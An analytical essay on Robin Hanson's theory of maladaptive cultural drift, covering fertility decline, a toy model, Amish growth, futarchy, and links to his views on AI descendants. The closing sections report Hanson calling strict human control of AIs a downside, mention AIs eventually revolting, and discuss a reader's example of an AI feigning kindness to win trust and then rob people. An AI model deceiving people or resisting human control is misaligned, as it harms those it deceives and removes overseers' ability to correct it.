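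Hanson expects AIs to do much more with their share than make paperclips, because he thinks they will inherit much from us. But someone who shares Yudkowsky's low opinion of AI values has even more reason to want a law that holds, since people living well in one corner of a universe of paperclips would be much better than paperclips everywhere. The law would protect those people from the AIs, but it wouldn't stop the people's own values from changing.

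## Hanson's theory of maladaptive cultural drift

After years of telling people to be calm about changing values, Hanson began to warn in 2024 that some such changes could bring down the present civilisation. He thinks modern societies keep changing their shared norms without a reliable way to tell which changes help them last. He calls this *cultural drift*, and expects it to shrink the world's population and economy until another culture takes over.

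### From birth rates to culture

Hanson came to the theory through his interest in falling birth rates. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says he noticed more than a decade ago that falling fertility was important and neglected, then lost track of it. He returned to it when he saw that standard models of economic growth predict an end to innovation if the population keeps shrinking. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on his university's website, includes interviews about fertility from November 2022 and August 2023.

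When Hanson looked for the causes of falling fertility, he found about half a dozen cultural trends, such as later parenthood and the belief that each child needs a great deal of attention. He couldn't see why so many norms would go wrong in the same direction at once, so he put fertility aside and read the research on how cultures evolve.

Quillette published Hanson's essay "Beware Cultural Drift" in April 2024. Discussing it on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he said he had realised only in the previous few months that low fertility was a symptom of something deeper and harder to fix. *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (Hanson, 2024), published in May, suggested a new name for the problem. At Manifest, a forecasting conference, he warned that year of "hell to pay", according to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*. *Our Big Oops*, online by February 2025, is his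 most compact statement of the theory. In October 2026 he was still trying out slogans for it, and warned that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

### Why inventions can improve while norms get worse

Humans copy one another's behaviour far better than other animals do. If some habits help the people who have them, and others copy those people, useful habits build up over generations even when nobody knows why they work. Hanson calls this humanity's superpower and credits it more than individual intelligence for human success.

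The process works well for anything that one person or firm can change alone. A farmer can try a new seed on one field, and her neighbours can copy her if the crop is good. But she alone can't change the age at which people expect to marry. If everybody else studies until 25, a woman who wants to marry at 19 will find few men her age who are ready, and may lose the respect of her friends. Hanson uses "culture" narrowly, to mean shared norms like this and *status markers*, the signs people use to decide whom to admire, such as a degree or a demanding career. He argues that because individuals can't easily change these norms and markers, they improve mainly when whole cultures with better norms grow and those with worse ones disappear.

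Hanson compares cultures to species. Members of a species must share many features to breed, so those features change mainly through competition between species. Rivers, rainforests and coral reefs divide life into many small species. Each has less room to improve internally than a large species, yet Hanson says more of the life on Earth today descends from such divided habitats. Asked how much more, he said the difference was substantial but that he would have to go back to the papers.

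Hanson also compares cultures to companies. He says most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones, and that the culture of a successful firm usually gets worse with time. Managers can't prevent this, even though they can fire almost anyone and would make a fortune if they succeeded. Jim Rutt, who had run several companies, told Hanson that he took over one with 110 employees and that only ten of them were left after a year. Three years on, the company had 400 people, and a few of the old bad habits had still passed to the newcomers.

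Rutt also pointed out a weakness in this evidence. Most new firms fail, so those that survive ten years do so partly through luck, which tends not to last. A firm can therefore decline after early success even if its culture hasn't changed.

The interviewer raised the further difficulty that cultures don't have clear edges as species do. Finance departments in different companies, for example, may have more in common with one another than with the engineers in their own companies. Hanson agreed, and said we should ask of each behaviour how large a group has to change together. He worries most about behaviours that nearly the whole world would have to change together. His example is the sale of human organs, which he says only Iran permits. Even if the practice worked very well there, it could hardly spread while every other country forbade it.

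People who welcome a new norm usually justify it by saying either that circumstances have changed, as when contraception made casual sex less likely to produce unwanted babies, or that people have learned something, for instance that tolerating homosexuality does no harm. Hanson told Rutt that either reason could be right in a particular case, but that he can rarely find a new fact or argument that changed people's minds.

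He also has a reason to distrust changes that make people's behaviour more consistent with their deepest goals. Selection acts directly on what people do and only indirectly on their reasons. Suppose villagers marry young and believe they do it to be happy. If their great-grandchildren discover that people who marry late are happier, they may drop the custom and feel they have corrected a mistake. But the early marriages kept the village going, and nothing had ever tested whether people who pursued happiness in other ways would leave descendants.

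### Four conditions over three centuries

Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving on a winding road. A car stays on the road if the driver can see ahead and steer quickly enough for the speed, and it will crash if enough of these conditions worsen. He names four such conditions for cultures and thinks all four have worsened.

| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| **Variety** | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, with one culture shared by elites |
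| **Selection pressure** | Frequent famine, war and disease | Mostly differences in birth rates |
| **Change in the environment** | Population doubles in about 1,000 years | Economy doubles in under 20 years |
| **Internal drift** | People try to keep customs as they are | People admire those who change them |

In Hanson's account, a typical peasant culture was a village and its surroundings, with about a thousand people. The world had roughly 600 million people in 1700, so his figure of hundreds of thousands of cultures is about right. Empires took taxes and soldiers from these villages but mostly left their customs alone. Then national governments imposed a common language, schooling and market, often by force. Hanson says that in the last century the elites of different nations have merged too. Brazilians he meets tell him that the world should value Brazil's distinctive culture, but also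 that they themselves would fit into any international organisation.

He cites the Covid pandemic as an example of this uniformity, because within a month or two nearly every government dropped the standard advice and adopted the same new plan. He has a point about the first weeks, but governments did try different policies. Sweden kept most of its schools open, and China kept strict controls until late 2022.

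Selection pressure on cultures fell because people became rich, healthy and peaceful. A village in 1700 that adopted a harmful marriage custom might not survive the next famine, and its neighbours would take over its land. The most recent case Hanson cites of a large culture losing out in this way is the Austrian empire, after the First World War. Birth rates still favour some cultures over others, but this kind of selection takes centuries, while a famine could wipe out a village in one winter.

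Meanwhile, norms have had to adapt to faster change. Hanson measures the rate of change by how quickly the world economy doubles, and finds that it has risen about fiftyfold. This measure is crude, because an economy can grow by producing more of the same goods without requiring new norms. But the moves from farm to city and from factory to office did change what kinds of family life were practical, and each took only a few generations.

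Internal drift is change that would happen in a culture even if its surroundings stayed the same. Hanson thinks most people before about 1900 tried to live as their parents had. Then artists and intellectuals began to treat changing the culture as an achievement, and teenagers brought together in secondary schools formed their own cultures. In his surveys, the young won at least three quarters of the conflicts between young and old. He wouldn't mind this if youth movements chose their causes by asking what would help their society last, but he sees no sign that they do. Some of the drift has a predictable direction, because people slip back towards the laziness, selfishness and forager habits that harsher conditions had trained out of them.

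### A toy model

In a simple model of how these changes combine, the norms that would best help a culture persist move a distance *v* each generation. Selection then closes a fraction *s* of the gap between those norms and the culture's actual norms before the best norms move again. The gap settles at *v*/*s*, where selection closes as much of it each generation as the movement adds.

In an example with invented numbers, *v* is 1 and *s* is 0.5 in the old world, which gives a gap of 2. If *v* rises to 5 and *s* falls to 0.05, the gap settles at 100. The table shows how the gap would grow if only one condition changed, and if both did.

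| Generations after the change | Faster environment only (*v* = 5, *s* = 0.5) | Weaker selection only (*v* = 1, *s* = 0.05) | Both (*v* = 5, *s* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 47 |
| 40 | 10 | 18 | 87 |
| Eventually | 10 | 20 | 100 |

One change alone makes the gap five times as large and the other makes it ten times as large, so together they make it fifty times as large. Variety affects the model through *s*, because selection can act only on cultures that exist. If every culture has the same bad norm, none can replace the others by having a better one.

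Internal drift matters more if it has a direction. A steady push of 5 per generation away from the best norms has the same effect as a faster-changing environment. If the push is equally likely to go either way, much of it cancels out. With *s* at 0.05, random steps of 5 would typically leave norms about 16 from where they should be, compared with 100 for the steady push. Hanson's theory is more worrying if norms are slipping back towards something in human nature than if activists are pushing them in random directions.

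After four generations, or about a century, the gap in the last column has reached only a fifth of its eventual size. So a society in serious trouble might still look healthy, which makes the theory more alarming and harder to refute. The model also assumes that only selection among cultures can correct a norm. If people noticed their mistakes and deliberately closed another 20 per cent of the gap each generation, the gap would settle at 20 instead of 100. Hanson doubts that people do this now.

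### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. The United Nations estimates that women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and 2.25 in 2024, and that more than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the number a population needs to replace itself. The United States is at about 1.6. South Korea was at 0.75 in 2024, and at that rate each generation would be little more than a third as large as the one before. The UN projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

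Hanson's case for a cultural cause rests partly on the Mormons. In 1900 they had distinctive families and many children. Their church then chose to bring them closer to the rest of American society, and he says their fertility now follows the national trend with a lag of about twenty years. He concludes that to keep unusual norms for long, a group needs to be *insular*, meaning that its members have little contact with outsiders.

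Iran is a harder case for him. He cites it as a country that defies world opinion on organ sales, and its government rejects much of what Western elites believe about women and religion. Yet its fertility fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about 1.7. Perhaps Iranians have absorbed the world's norms about family size while resisting others. But child survival also improved there, and city life, schooling and contraception spread, which could have reduced family size even without a shared world culture. Hanson would say that norms needed to adapt to these new circumstances and did so badly. That is consistent with his theory, but it means we can't tell from low fertility alone which of his four conditions is to blame.

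In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson adds other possible symptoms of maladaptive drift, including mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law and excessive spending on medicine and education. These are much weaker evidence, because each has plenty of other explanations, and a country can waste a lot of money on hospitals without its people dying out or its culture spreading less.

The claim that fewer people will produce less innovation relies on growth models in which ideas come from people. If a population shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, the total number of years its members will live from now on is only about a hundred times its present size, and half of those years fall within the first seventy. If each year of life yields a fixed number of new ideas on average, the total number of future ideas is limited too. Hanson expects innovation to stop long before the last person dies. He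 thinks societies will then become less liberal, because many of them had copied liberal ways from richer and more inventive rivals.

The interviewer later wrote up his doubts in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. He notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, said his results were not a forecast. He also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the modern study of cultural evolution. Boyd thinks science and engineering now depend much less on population size than village crafts did, because universities and laboratories pass on knowledge efficiently. Boyd would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but he thinks 10 billion is a lot. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

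Boyd is right that innovation depends on more than population size. Britain started the Industrial Revolution, while countries with far larger populations did not. But this doesn't help much if the population shrinks indefinitely, because even excellent laboratories need staff and taxpayers. It is very uncertain how soon a shortage of researchers would matter, and the calculation leaves out AI, which could do the missing researchers' work.

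### Whether the Amish will take over

Hanson expects insular religious groups with high birth rates to replace the present civilisation. His examples are the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, and the Amish, who are Christians of Swiss and German origin who farm in North America and avoid much modern technology. He says the Amish number 400,000 and have doubled every twenty years for more than a century.

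The arithmetic is correct. Growing from 400,000 to 8 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, which takes about 14.3 doublings, or 286 years at 20 years per doubling. Researchers at Elizabethtown College estimate that there were about 411,000 Amish in 2025. Starting from that figure shortens the time by less than a year. The doubling time matters far more. At 25 years per doubling the Amish would need 357 years, and at 30 years they would need 429.

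The doubling time depends on how many children couples have and how many of those children stay. Suppose, for example, that a generation lasts 27 years and all the children survive and marry.

| Children per couple | Share who stay | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 20 years |
| 6 | 60% | 32 years |
| 4 | 60% | 103 years |
| 4 | 50% | Never |

So a fairly small change in both numbers would stop the takeover, and there are several reasons to expect one. Farmland gets scarcer as a group grows, and members who take jobs in town meet more outsiders. The Amish also sell to the surrounding economy and rely on its hospitals and police, so they could not live as they do now if they were most of the world. The Mormons show how quickly a large group can lose its high birth rate once it stops keeping itself apart from outsiders.

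Hanson's historical precedent is the early Christians, who he says doubled every twenty years for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire. Fifteen doublings would turn 1,000 people into 33 million, so such growth is possible. But the early Christians converted many adults, which the Amish hardly try to do. A closer precedent may be the Puritans who came to America on the *Mayflower*. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* mentions estimates that a tenth of Americans descend from them, and very few of those descendants live as Puritans.

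The interviewer thought small towns and strict sects could go on supplying the cities with people indefinitely, since many of his friends in San Francisco and New York have few children but come from large families. Hanson answered that these people come because the cities are large and rich. He said the mainstream would have less to offer as it shrank, and people who leave a strict sect in 2250 might not find a technological civilisation to join.

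Hanson admits that his projection is naive, but thinks it more likely than any other equally detailed scenario. That is a modest claim, since any detailed scenario for the year 2300 is very unlikely. Trends can also reverse suddenly. American women had a little over two children each in the mid-1930s and more than three and a half in the late 1950s, though no culture had died out in between. Nobody extending the 1930s trend would have predicted this baby boom, although it ended within a generation.

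### Copying the successful

Boyd and Richerson offer another explanation for low fertility. People copy prestigious people, and in modern societies prestige goes mostly to those who spent their twenties on education and work. Those people tend to have small families, so anyone who imitates them copies their family size along with their career. A norm can spread well this way even while it reduces the number of children its followers have. Similarly, the peacock's tail makes the bird easier to catch but spreads because peahens prefer it.

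Suppose that 1,000 people belong to a prestigious culture whose couples have 1.4 children, and another 1,000 to a traditional culture whose couples have three. The first group has 700 children and the second has 1,500. If 40 per cent of the traditional children grow up to join the prestigious culture, it will have 1,300 members and the traditional one will have 900. The prestigious culture has grown by 30 per cent even though its couples have too few children to replace themselves. But the traditional culture has shrunk, and if these rates stay the same, the prestigious one will also begin to shrink after three generations, because too few traditional children will be left to join it.

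A norm can be adaptive for a culture, which gains members, but maladaptive for the families who follow it. It becomes maladaptive for the culture too only when too few outsiders are left to recruit. Medieval cities lasted for centuries even though more people died in them than were born, because migrants from the countryside made up the difference.

Hanson can accept most of this account. He agrees that people copy elites, but says the trouble is that the markers of elite status have themselves drifted, with nothing to correct them. But the two explanations imply different remedies. If prestige is the main cause, a society might raise its birth rate by making parents more admired, without restoring competition among whole cultures. Hanson would ask what would keep parenthood prestigious for the next three hundred years.

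### What kind of drift, and in how many cultures

Biologists use "drift" more narrowly than Hanson does. *Genetic drift* is a purely random change in how common a gene is. It is strongest in small populations, just as ten coin tosses are much more likely than ten thousand to come out 70 per cent heads. By this definition, a single world culture with billions of members should drift very little, and several of Hanson's readers have complained that he chose the wrong word.

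Hanson uses "drift" in a more ordinary sense, as when a log drifts down a river. On The Jim Rutt Show he applied the word to any change that comes neither from selection nor from an inherited tendency to behave differently in different conditions, and he told the interviewer that the name is provisional. The biologists' meaning fits his theory better if the population consists of cultures rather than people. A world with three large cultures is then a very small population, and bad luck in one or two of them could do great damage.

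This depends on whether cultures are the right things to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* more or less takes the importance of cultural evolution for granted and treats how to build theories of it as the open question. Many researchers study ideas that pass from mind to mind and can spread or vanish within a few years. Slavery lost its respectability across much of the world because people abandoned the practice, without the slave-owning nations dying out. If norms can often change like this, selection among them is much faster than Hanson allows. He would answer that people chose among those norms for reasons unrelated to whether a society would last.

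Other critics doubt that there is one world culture. Rutt pointed to the differences between China, the Islamic world and the West, and to the two hostile halves of American politics. Hanson replied that people exaggerate these differences, and that modern multiculturalism celebrates foreign food and festivals but not foreign views on gender or family. He said many people had expected China to ignore Western scruples and use genetic engineering to produce cleverer children, but it hadn't done so on any significant scale. He added that even ten separate cultures would be very few compared with the hundreds of thousands that once existed.

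He is right about the size of the fall, but ten may be enough for some purposes. A government that wants to raise its birth rate needs only one successful example to copy, and nations do watch one another. So far Israel is the only rich country to have provided a lasting example. Even many secular women there have more children than women in other rich countries.

The most natural objection to Hanson's theory is that life has improved. Child deaths have more than halved since 1990, more people can read than ever before, and migrants risk their lives to join the culture that Hanson considers broken. He expects medicine and technology to improve, because they can vary within a culture, and says a culture can be very pleasant to live in and still fail to last. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any news will seem to fit if good results come from technology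 and bad ones from drifting norms. A clearer test would be whether a large, open and rich society could use persuasion to bring its birth rate back above replacement and keep it there for several generations. If one did, that would be strong evidence that norms can recover without whole cultures dying.

### What Hanson would do about it

The most direct remedy would be to restore the conditions of 1700. Poverty, war and disease would strengthen selection, and dividing the world into many isolated societies would bring back variety. Hanson mentions both options but doesn't recommend them, because poverty, war and disease would be horrible, and isolation would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation.

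Hanson has more sympathy for creating new sects. Very few of the thousands of cults founded in recent centuries became insular communities with many children, so he thinks the world may need ten or a hundred times as many attempts. Most people dislike cults too much to fund them. Members also have to give things up to stay insular. The Amish, for example, do without cars partly because people who travel by horse and buggy meet fewer outsiders.

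In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson reduces his list to three options and calls each a long shot. One is to let profit-seeking firms run much more of life, because the areas they already run, such as technology and commerce, seem to him to adapt well. Parents might receive a share of the taxes their children will pay as adults, and could sell that share to investors. Companies might govern towns. Charities might be free to reinvest their returns for centuries, which would make capital so plentiful that investors would care much more about the distant future.

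The last proposal would make the first more effective. Suppose a child will pay $10,000 a year in tax for forty years, starting at 23, and her parents receive the right to a tenth of it. Investors who want a return of 5 per cent would pay about $5,900 for that right when she is born. If the normal return were only 2 per cent, they would pay about $17,700. Both sums are small compared with the cost of raising a child, so the share would have to be much larger to change many people's minds about having children.

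Hanson went further in the interview, saying that if firms could raise children and sell them at 18, they would produce a great many, and that people should at least keep the idea under consideration. He acknowledged that this would be slavery. The idea shows how much one could sacrifice by treating a culture's survival as the only goal. The interviewer worried that markets had helped dissolve the old peasant cultures. Hanson blamed national governments, which he said had built large markets to pay for larger armies.

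Competition keeps business healthy largely because bad firms close and their staff and customers go elsewhere. If companies ran towns and schools, they would have to be free to fail too, and the people living in a failed town would bear much of the harm.

Hanson's favourite option is *futarchy*, a form of government he invented, in which voters choose a goal and betting markets choose the policies. Suppose the goal is to have a million people living in space as soon as possible, and parliament is considering a law to shorten university courses. Traders bet on when the goal will be reached in two markets. Bets in the first count only if the law passes, and bets in the second count only if it doesn't. If the prices imply 2190 with the law and 2210 without it, the law passes, and everybody who bet in the second market gets their money back.

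He picked this goal because a declining civilisation could not reach it. He doubts that voters would make sacrifices to prevent cultural drift, but thinks they might come to regard settling space, or ending death from old age, as sacred, and be ashamed to give it up. Protecting nature would not work as a goal, because a shrinking population could do that.

Futarchy would be very hard to try out for this purpose. No one has run a country this way, and traders would be betting on events that perhaps none of them will live to see, although they could still profit from price changes. A government could also meet the target without serving its purpose, for example by keeping a million people in cramped capsules at ruinous expense. Hanson admits that the markets would protect only what voters had named. He could add open intellectual inquiry, which he values most, but each extra goal would make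 the main one harder to achieve. Citizens would also have to let the government push their values in directions they hadn't chosen, through taxes or even films, and he expects most Westerners to resent this.

The remaining option is for smaller groups to make long-term survival their goal. Markets would estimate how well a group will be doing in a few centuries, and its leaders would gain or lose money as the estimate rose or fell. This needs far fewer people than futarchy for a whole country. But few people today care about this goal, and anyone who proposes it will remind others of the Social Darwinists, who used talk of fitness to excuse cruelty.

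All three options work only for fairly insular groups, because a town that shares the world's status markers will share its mistakes whoever governs it. Hanson has since come to see the promising remedies as ways for people to learn to manage a culture deliberately, much as a good executive tries to manage a firm's. In *Our Big Oops* he called the most radical version an "end of culture", meaning that something other than natural selection would mostly decide what people value. Someone would then have to choose those values, and he says that even executives who can fire almost everyone usually fail to keep a single company's culture from decaying.

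## Whether Hanson can fear cultural drift and still accept alien descendants

Hanson's warning about cultural drift sounds odd from someone who had spent years telling people not to mourn the values their descendants would lose. In *The Age of Em*, he tells readers that their descendants will probably differ from them as much as they differ from their own ancestors, and so will seem quite strange (quoted by his George Mason colleague Bryan Caplan on Econlib, 2016). But eight years later, he told the audience at Manifest that people might throw away much of "the precious things we are creating and collecting". In a post called "Betrayed by Culture", quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he wrote that he felt betrayed and adrift and could not stay loyal to his own culture.

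Hanson holds both views at once, fearing cultural drift while accepting alien descendants. He published "Don't Other AIs" on 25 September 2026 and "Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift" nine days later. But if people in 1700 had no good reason to stop us from existing, it isn't obvious why Hanson should regret the Amish replacing our culture.

### From whose standpoint drift is bad

A Less Wrong reader raised this difficulty in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*. Hanson had said at Manifest that people can view culture from the inside or the outside, and that he wanted his audience to view it from the outside. The reader points out that from the outside, a world in which the Amish replace modern liberals looks like selection working as it should, because a culture that couldn't keep up its numbers lost to one that could. Yet Hanson worries that innovation will stop for centuries,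 that the world will become less liberal and that much of what we have made will be lost. Those are worries from inside the losing culture, and the Amish would share few of them. The reader does share them, but thinks Hanson could simply have said that liberal societies have too few children and that illiberal ones will overtake them.

Hanson replied in the comments that the reader had understood him. He wrote that we value things about our culture that very different cultures would not preserve, and that people who liked the cultures of the Roman Empire should have wanted to prevent its fall and the replacement of those cultures by Christian culture. He had talked about an outside view to get people to notice the danger. He added that today's culture is so global that its fall would probably do damage almost everywhere.

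This answer is sensible as far as it goes. A man who feels well may learn from a scan that he has a tumour, but he already knew that he wanted to live. Hanson's theory of cultural evolution can likewise give people who already want to keep their culture reason to think it is in trouble.

The Roman example, though, weakens Hanson's usual reply to people who want to stop AIs from replacing human values, which is that our ancestors would have stopped us too and we are glad they couldn't. Medieval Christians were no doubt equally glad that the last pagan emperors had failed to save the old religion. If a pagan was still right to want to save it, then people today can be right to want human values to last, as Yudkowsky does, even if their successors would be content without them.

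### The argument from lineage

Hanson has another answer, which doesn't rely on anyone's fondness for the present. Under one of his posts on Overcoming Bias, a reader said it was unclear what "maladaptive" could mean for values. Did Hanson want to judge a culture by its happiness, its well-being or the size of its population? He replied that he was talking about behaviour that is adaptive "for you or me", since we are all biological, and that people who don't behave adaptively soon have no lineage left. His argument seems to be this:

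1. You have some aims for your lineage in the distant future.
2. Your lineage can't achieve them if it has died out.
3. A lineage that goes on behaving maladaptively dies out.
4. So you have a reason to want your lineage to be adaptive, whatever your other aims are.

The conclusion is useful because it applies to people who agree about almost nothing else. A family that wants to keep its faith for three hundred years and one that wants to keep its string quartet that long both need someone to be around then.

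Not everyone's goals depend on having descendants. A doctor who wants to rid the world of malaria can succeed without any. Another of Hanson's readers imagined an unusually intelligent therapsid, one of the ancient animals from which mammals descend. The reader asked why it should care whether there would be mice in 200 million years, or mind if a similar animal descended from a lizard lived in the same places instead.

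It is also unclear whose lineage is about to end. Hanson said at Manifest that humanity wouldn't go extinct if the Amish took over. A childless woman in Boston whose brother has six children in Ohio may have thousands of relatives in 2300, but few who share her opinions. A set of norms is in danger, and the third step supports Hanson's alarm only for people who count those norms as part of their lineage. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made a similar point, arguing that plenty of groups have many children, so the species is safe and some groups will outcompete others, which the commenter thought Hanson ought to celebrate.

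Even someone who cares about the norms needs more than survival. As an invented example, suppose a future that keeps all of a society's present values is worth 100 to its members, and one in which their culture dies out is worth 0. They can keep every value, give up some to improve their chances, or let competition determine which values survive.

| Policy | Chance that the culture lasts | Share of present values it keeps | Expected worth |
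|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every value | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Give up some | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Let competition decide | 90% | 5% | 4.5 |

Hanson is right that keeping everything is a poor choice in this case, but the most adaptive policy is the worst of the three. It would be better than the middle policy only if competition preserved more than a third of what the society cared about.

Some of Hanson's defenders read him as recommending the middle policy. One says he wants people to give up some of their values to save others that strict religious groups would drop, and points to a poll in which Hanson asked which changes people would accept, such as a larger role for grandparents in raising children. Another defender asked Hanson how to tell adaptive values from maladaptive ones, and reports him as saying that there is no easy way and people will have to make their bets.

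A critic in the same discussion thinks Hanson's position is inconsistent. If we can know which values are best without consulting cultural evolution, Hanson should defend his favourites as moral philosophers do and then show that competition would promote them. If we can't, he has no grounds for singling out innovation and complaining when selection discards it. This seems too strict. Hanson can know which values he prefers without consulting cultural evolution and still want to know which of them will survive it.

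The critic's other example is harder to answer. He imagines a button that would permanently lock in our present values without making extinction more likely, and he is sure Hanson wouldn't want anyone to press it. Someone who believes that everyone's welfare matters equally might gladly press it, because competition between groups may favour people who care mostly about their own group. The argument from lineage gives Hanson no reason to object, because the button wouldn't threaten survival. Hanson could reply that a world with fixed values would miss improvements nobody can foresee, but he would then be relying on an idea of improvement rather than on adaptiveness.

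Hanson doubts that we could hold a culture still. One reader asked him why we shouldn't stay in the "Dream Time", his name for the present age of wealth and weak selection, if life in a highly adaptive culture would be worse. Hanson replied, "We don't know how to stay just a bit maladaptive." In his view, drift keeps making our culture less adaptive, and only selection can stop it. This is his best reason for refusing to freeze a value that someone prizes, because people who try to freeze it will probably lose it anyway. But it depends on what people know how to do now. A government with very capable AIs might learn how to hold a culture still, and people who love the present could then reject Hanson's advice without being wrong about evolution.

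### What exactly has to be adaptive

Many of Hanson's readers complain that he uses "adaptive" for several kinds of success, even though succeeding at one can mean failing at another. The fullest version of this complaint is a comment on one of his Overcoming Bias posts about AI. A culture can be good at spreading itself or at helping its members have children, and an AI can be good at earning money for its owner, who then runs more copies of it. Hanson also compares cultures to firms, which have to make a profit.

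| What is adaptive | What it has to do | How this can hurt something else |
|---|---|---|
| A person's genes | Reach more descendants | A young man leaves a celibate sect to marry, and the sect shrinks |
| A culture | Gain and keep followers | The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, grew for decades by recruiting other people's children and adults |
| A firm | Make a profit and expand | Long hours raise profits and leave the staff little time for families |
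| An AI | Earn enough for people or other AIs to run more copies | The copies replace the workers who trained the first one |

The commenter argues that capitalism is highly maladaptive for the genes of people who live under it. Companies take up their time, advertisers offer them things that compete with having children, and the richest countries tend to have low birth rates, though that correlation could have other causes, such as schooling and contraception. The commenter doesn't conclude that capitalism is bad, because he thinks what is good depends on what people want, not on what would spread their genes. He also thinks that what helps survival depends on whose survival is considered. Nuclear weapons give a nation power and security, but when every nation reasons this way, they may all die.

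Hanson's reply about "you or me" doesn't settle which unit he means, because when he discussed loyalty to groups he counted memes as well as genes. If only genes count, AIs can do nothing for a lineage that has stopped having children. If culture counts too, low birth rates threaten the lineage only as long as no other humans or machines take up its culture. Hanson's fear about fertility and his hopes for AI are therefore consistent only if he treats culture as the lineage that matters most. Caplan had already objected in 2016 to counting ems as our descendants. He thought this was a philosophical position that had nothing to do with social science, and that a neutral author would have given half of *The Age of Em* to the lives of biological humans in the same period.

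Other readers think Hanson has the wrong diagnosis. They say modern culture is under very strong selection, and memes are outcompeting genes for people's time and energy. One compares us to livestock. Farmers keep as many chickens as suits them, and a culture that depends on schools, books and telephones may likewise do best with fewer people who spend longer learning. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that parasitism is not a good summary of the problem he has in mind. A defender of Hanson sees no conflict, since ideas that spread because they are memorable or bring status may be exactly the ones that are not selected for helping a society last.

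The two diagnoses do imply different remedies. More competition among cultures should help if norms go wrong because too little selection acts on them, but it could make matters worse if they go wrong because ideas that harm people spread well.

### How Hanson joins the two views

Hanson connects his fear of drift to his acceptance of strange descendants most fully in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He calls every remedy for human culture a long shot and names ems or human-level AI as the most likely fix. He estimates that about seventy years' worth of innovation remains before the long pause, and in this post he thinks digital minds probably won't arrive in time. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic about AI. If digital minds do arrive in time, owners can multiply them quickly in a competitive economy, and the resulting selection could restart healthy cultural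 evolution.

He examines that "could" in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, which was online by February 2026. He asks how digital minds would fare on each of the conditions he thinks have worsened for humans, given that everything in their world would change faster.

Selection would be much stronger among digital minds. Wages would fall to subsistence, as in Hanson's forecast for ems, and groups with bad norms could fail as villages did centuries ago. A reader asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent disease and poverty. It could probably prevent disease, but an AI that can't pay for its hardware stops running, which would be enough for selection to work. Hanson is less sure about the effect on variety. Cheap communication pushes towards a single world culture, but replacing human workers with digital ones would force many changes, which different groups might handle differently.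 He sees no reason to expect less internal drift, because minds made in our image might also admire people who overturn old norms.

So of the conditions he considers, only selection clearly improves. In the toy model of drift, weak selection and a fast-changing environment eventually left a gap of 100. If competition made selection close 50 per cent of the gap each generation instead of 5, and nothing else changed, the gap would fall from 100 to about 11 in six generations and eventually settle at 10. But the gap is the distance to whatever norms would best help an AI culture persist, so it could close almost completely while those norms moved away from everything people care about.

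Hanson worries that humans won't let this happen. If they keep AIs under strict control for fear of misalignment, the AIs can't form their own cultures and will drift along with ours. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work, in addition to the danger that the AIs eventually revolt. The word "enslave" in his other title refers to this kind of control. When a reader described an AI that wanted only to clean houses for almost no pay, Hanson said that subsistence wages were not slavery, and that his main test was whether digital minds could evolve their own culture.

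He was a little more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, which was online by July 2026 and seems to be the later of the two posts on digital culture. He observes that most people hate the idea of letting capitalism run more of human life but don't much mind letting it run AIs. People who loved AIs might protect them from the market, and people who hated them might force them to copy human culture, so Hanson would like people to see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic". In *The End of Culture*, he explains why he trusts capitalism with this role. He thinks drift came mostly from capitalism changing the parts of life it controls too fast for the other parts to keep up, so the mismatch should disappear if capitalism controls everything.

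Together, these posts answer the charge of contradiction. Hanson's acceptance of change has always been conditional. He is willing to let descendants value what they like, provided they can last, and he fears the present drift because he thinks it leads to a dead end. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says he still accepts changed values in digital minds, as long as those values change in roughly the ways and to roughly the degree that the values of biological humans would have changed without digital minds.

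This leaves the Amish, who can clearly last. Hanson replies that an Amish civilisation might also grow rich and peaceful and then start to drift. Digital minds would avoid this because their numbers would always grow until wages fell. The difference is real, but it means that digital minds are preferable because they would stay poor. Hanson accepts this more easily than most people would. Nearly everyone was poor until the last few centuries, and he objects to those who see little value in such lives. But he also regrets that an Amish world would be less liberal and less inventive, which has nothing to do with whether it would last.

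### Selection against inheritance

This cure is in more serious tension with Hanson's older reason for calm. He had argued that AIs will carry on laughter, friendship, law and much else because people are building them to share a human world, but he now wants strong competition to reshape their cultures. One reader asked why a bias towards kindness should survive ten generations of brutal selection among minds that think and reproduce far faster than we do. An AI that only pretended to be kind could win people's trust and then rob them, and would leave more copies of itself than a sincere one.

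Suppose that half of all AIs are sincerely kind and that kindness leaves them with 2 per cent fewer copies each generation. After a hundred generations they are 12 per cent of the population, and after two hundred they are under 2 per cent. If kindness instead brings them 2 per cent more copies, because others prefer to deal with them, they reach 88 per cent in the first hundred generations. Hanson believes that most of what we value persists because it is useful, and for law and trust he may well be right. But the stronger the selection, the more his calm depends on this belief, since AIs will keep little merely because they got it from us.

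Hanson's historical comparison doesn't help his case much. When asked why dominant AI cultures wouldn't exterminate humans, he said that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers and industrial societies aren't exterminating traditional farmers. A reader replied that foragers survived mainly on land that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want.

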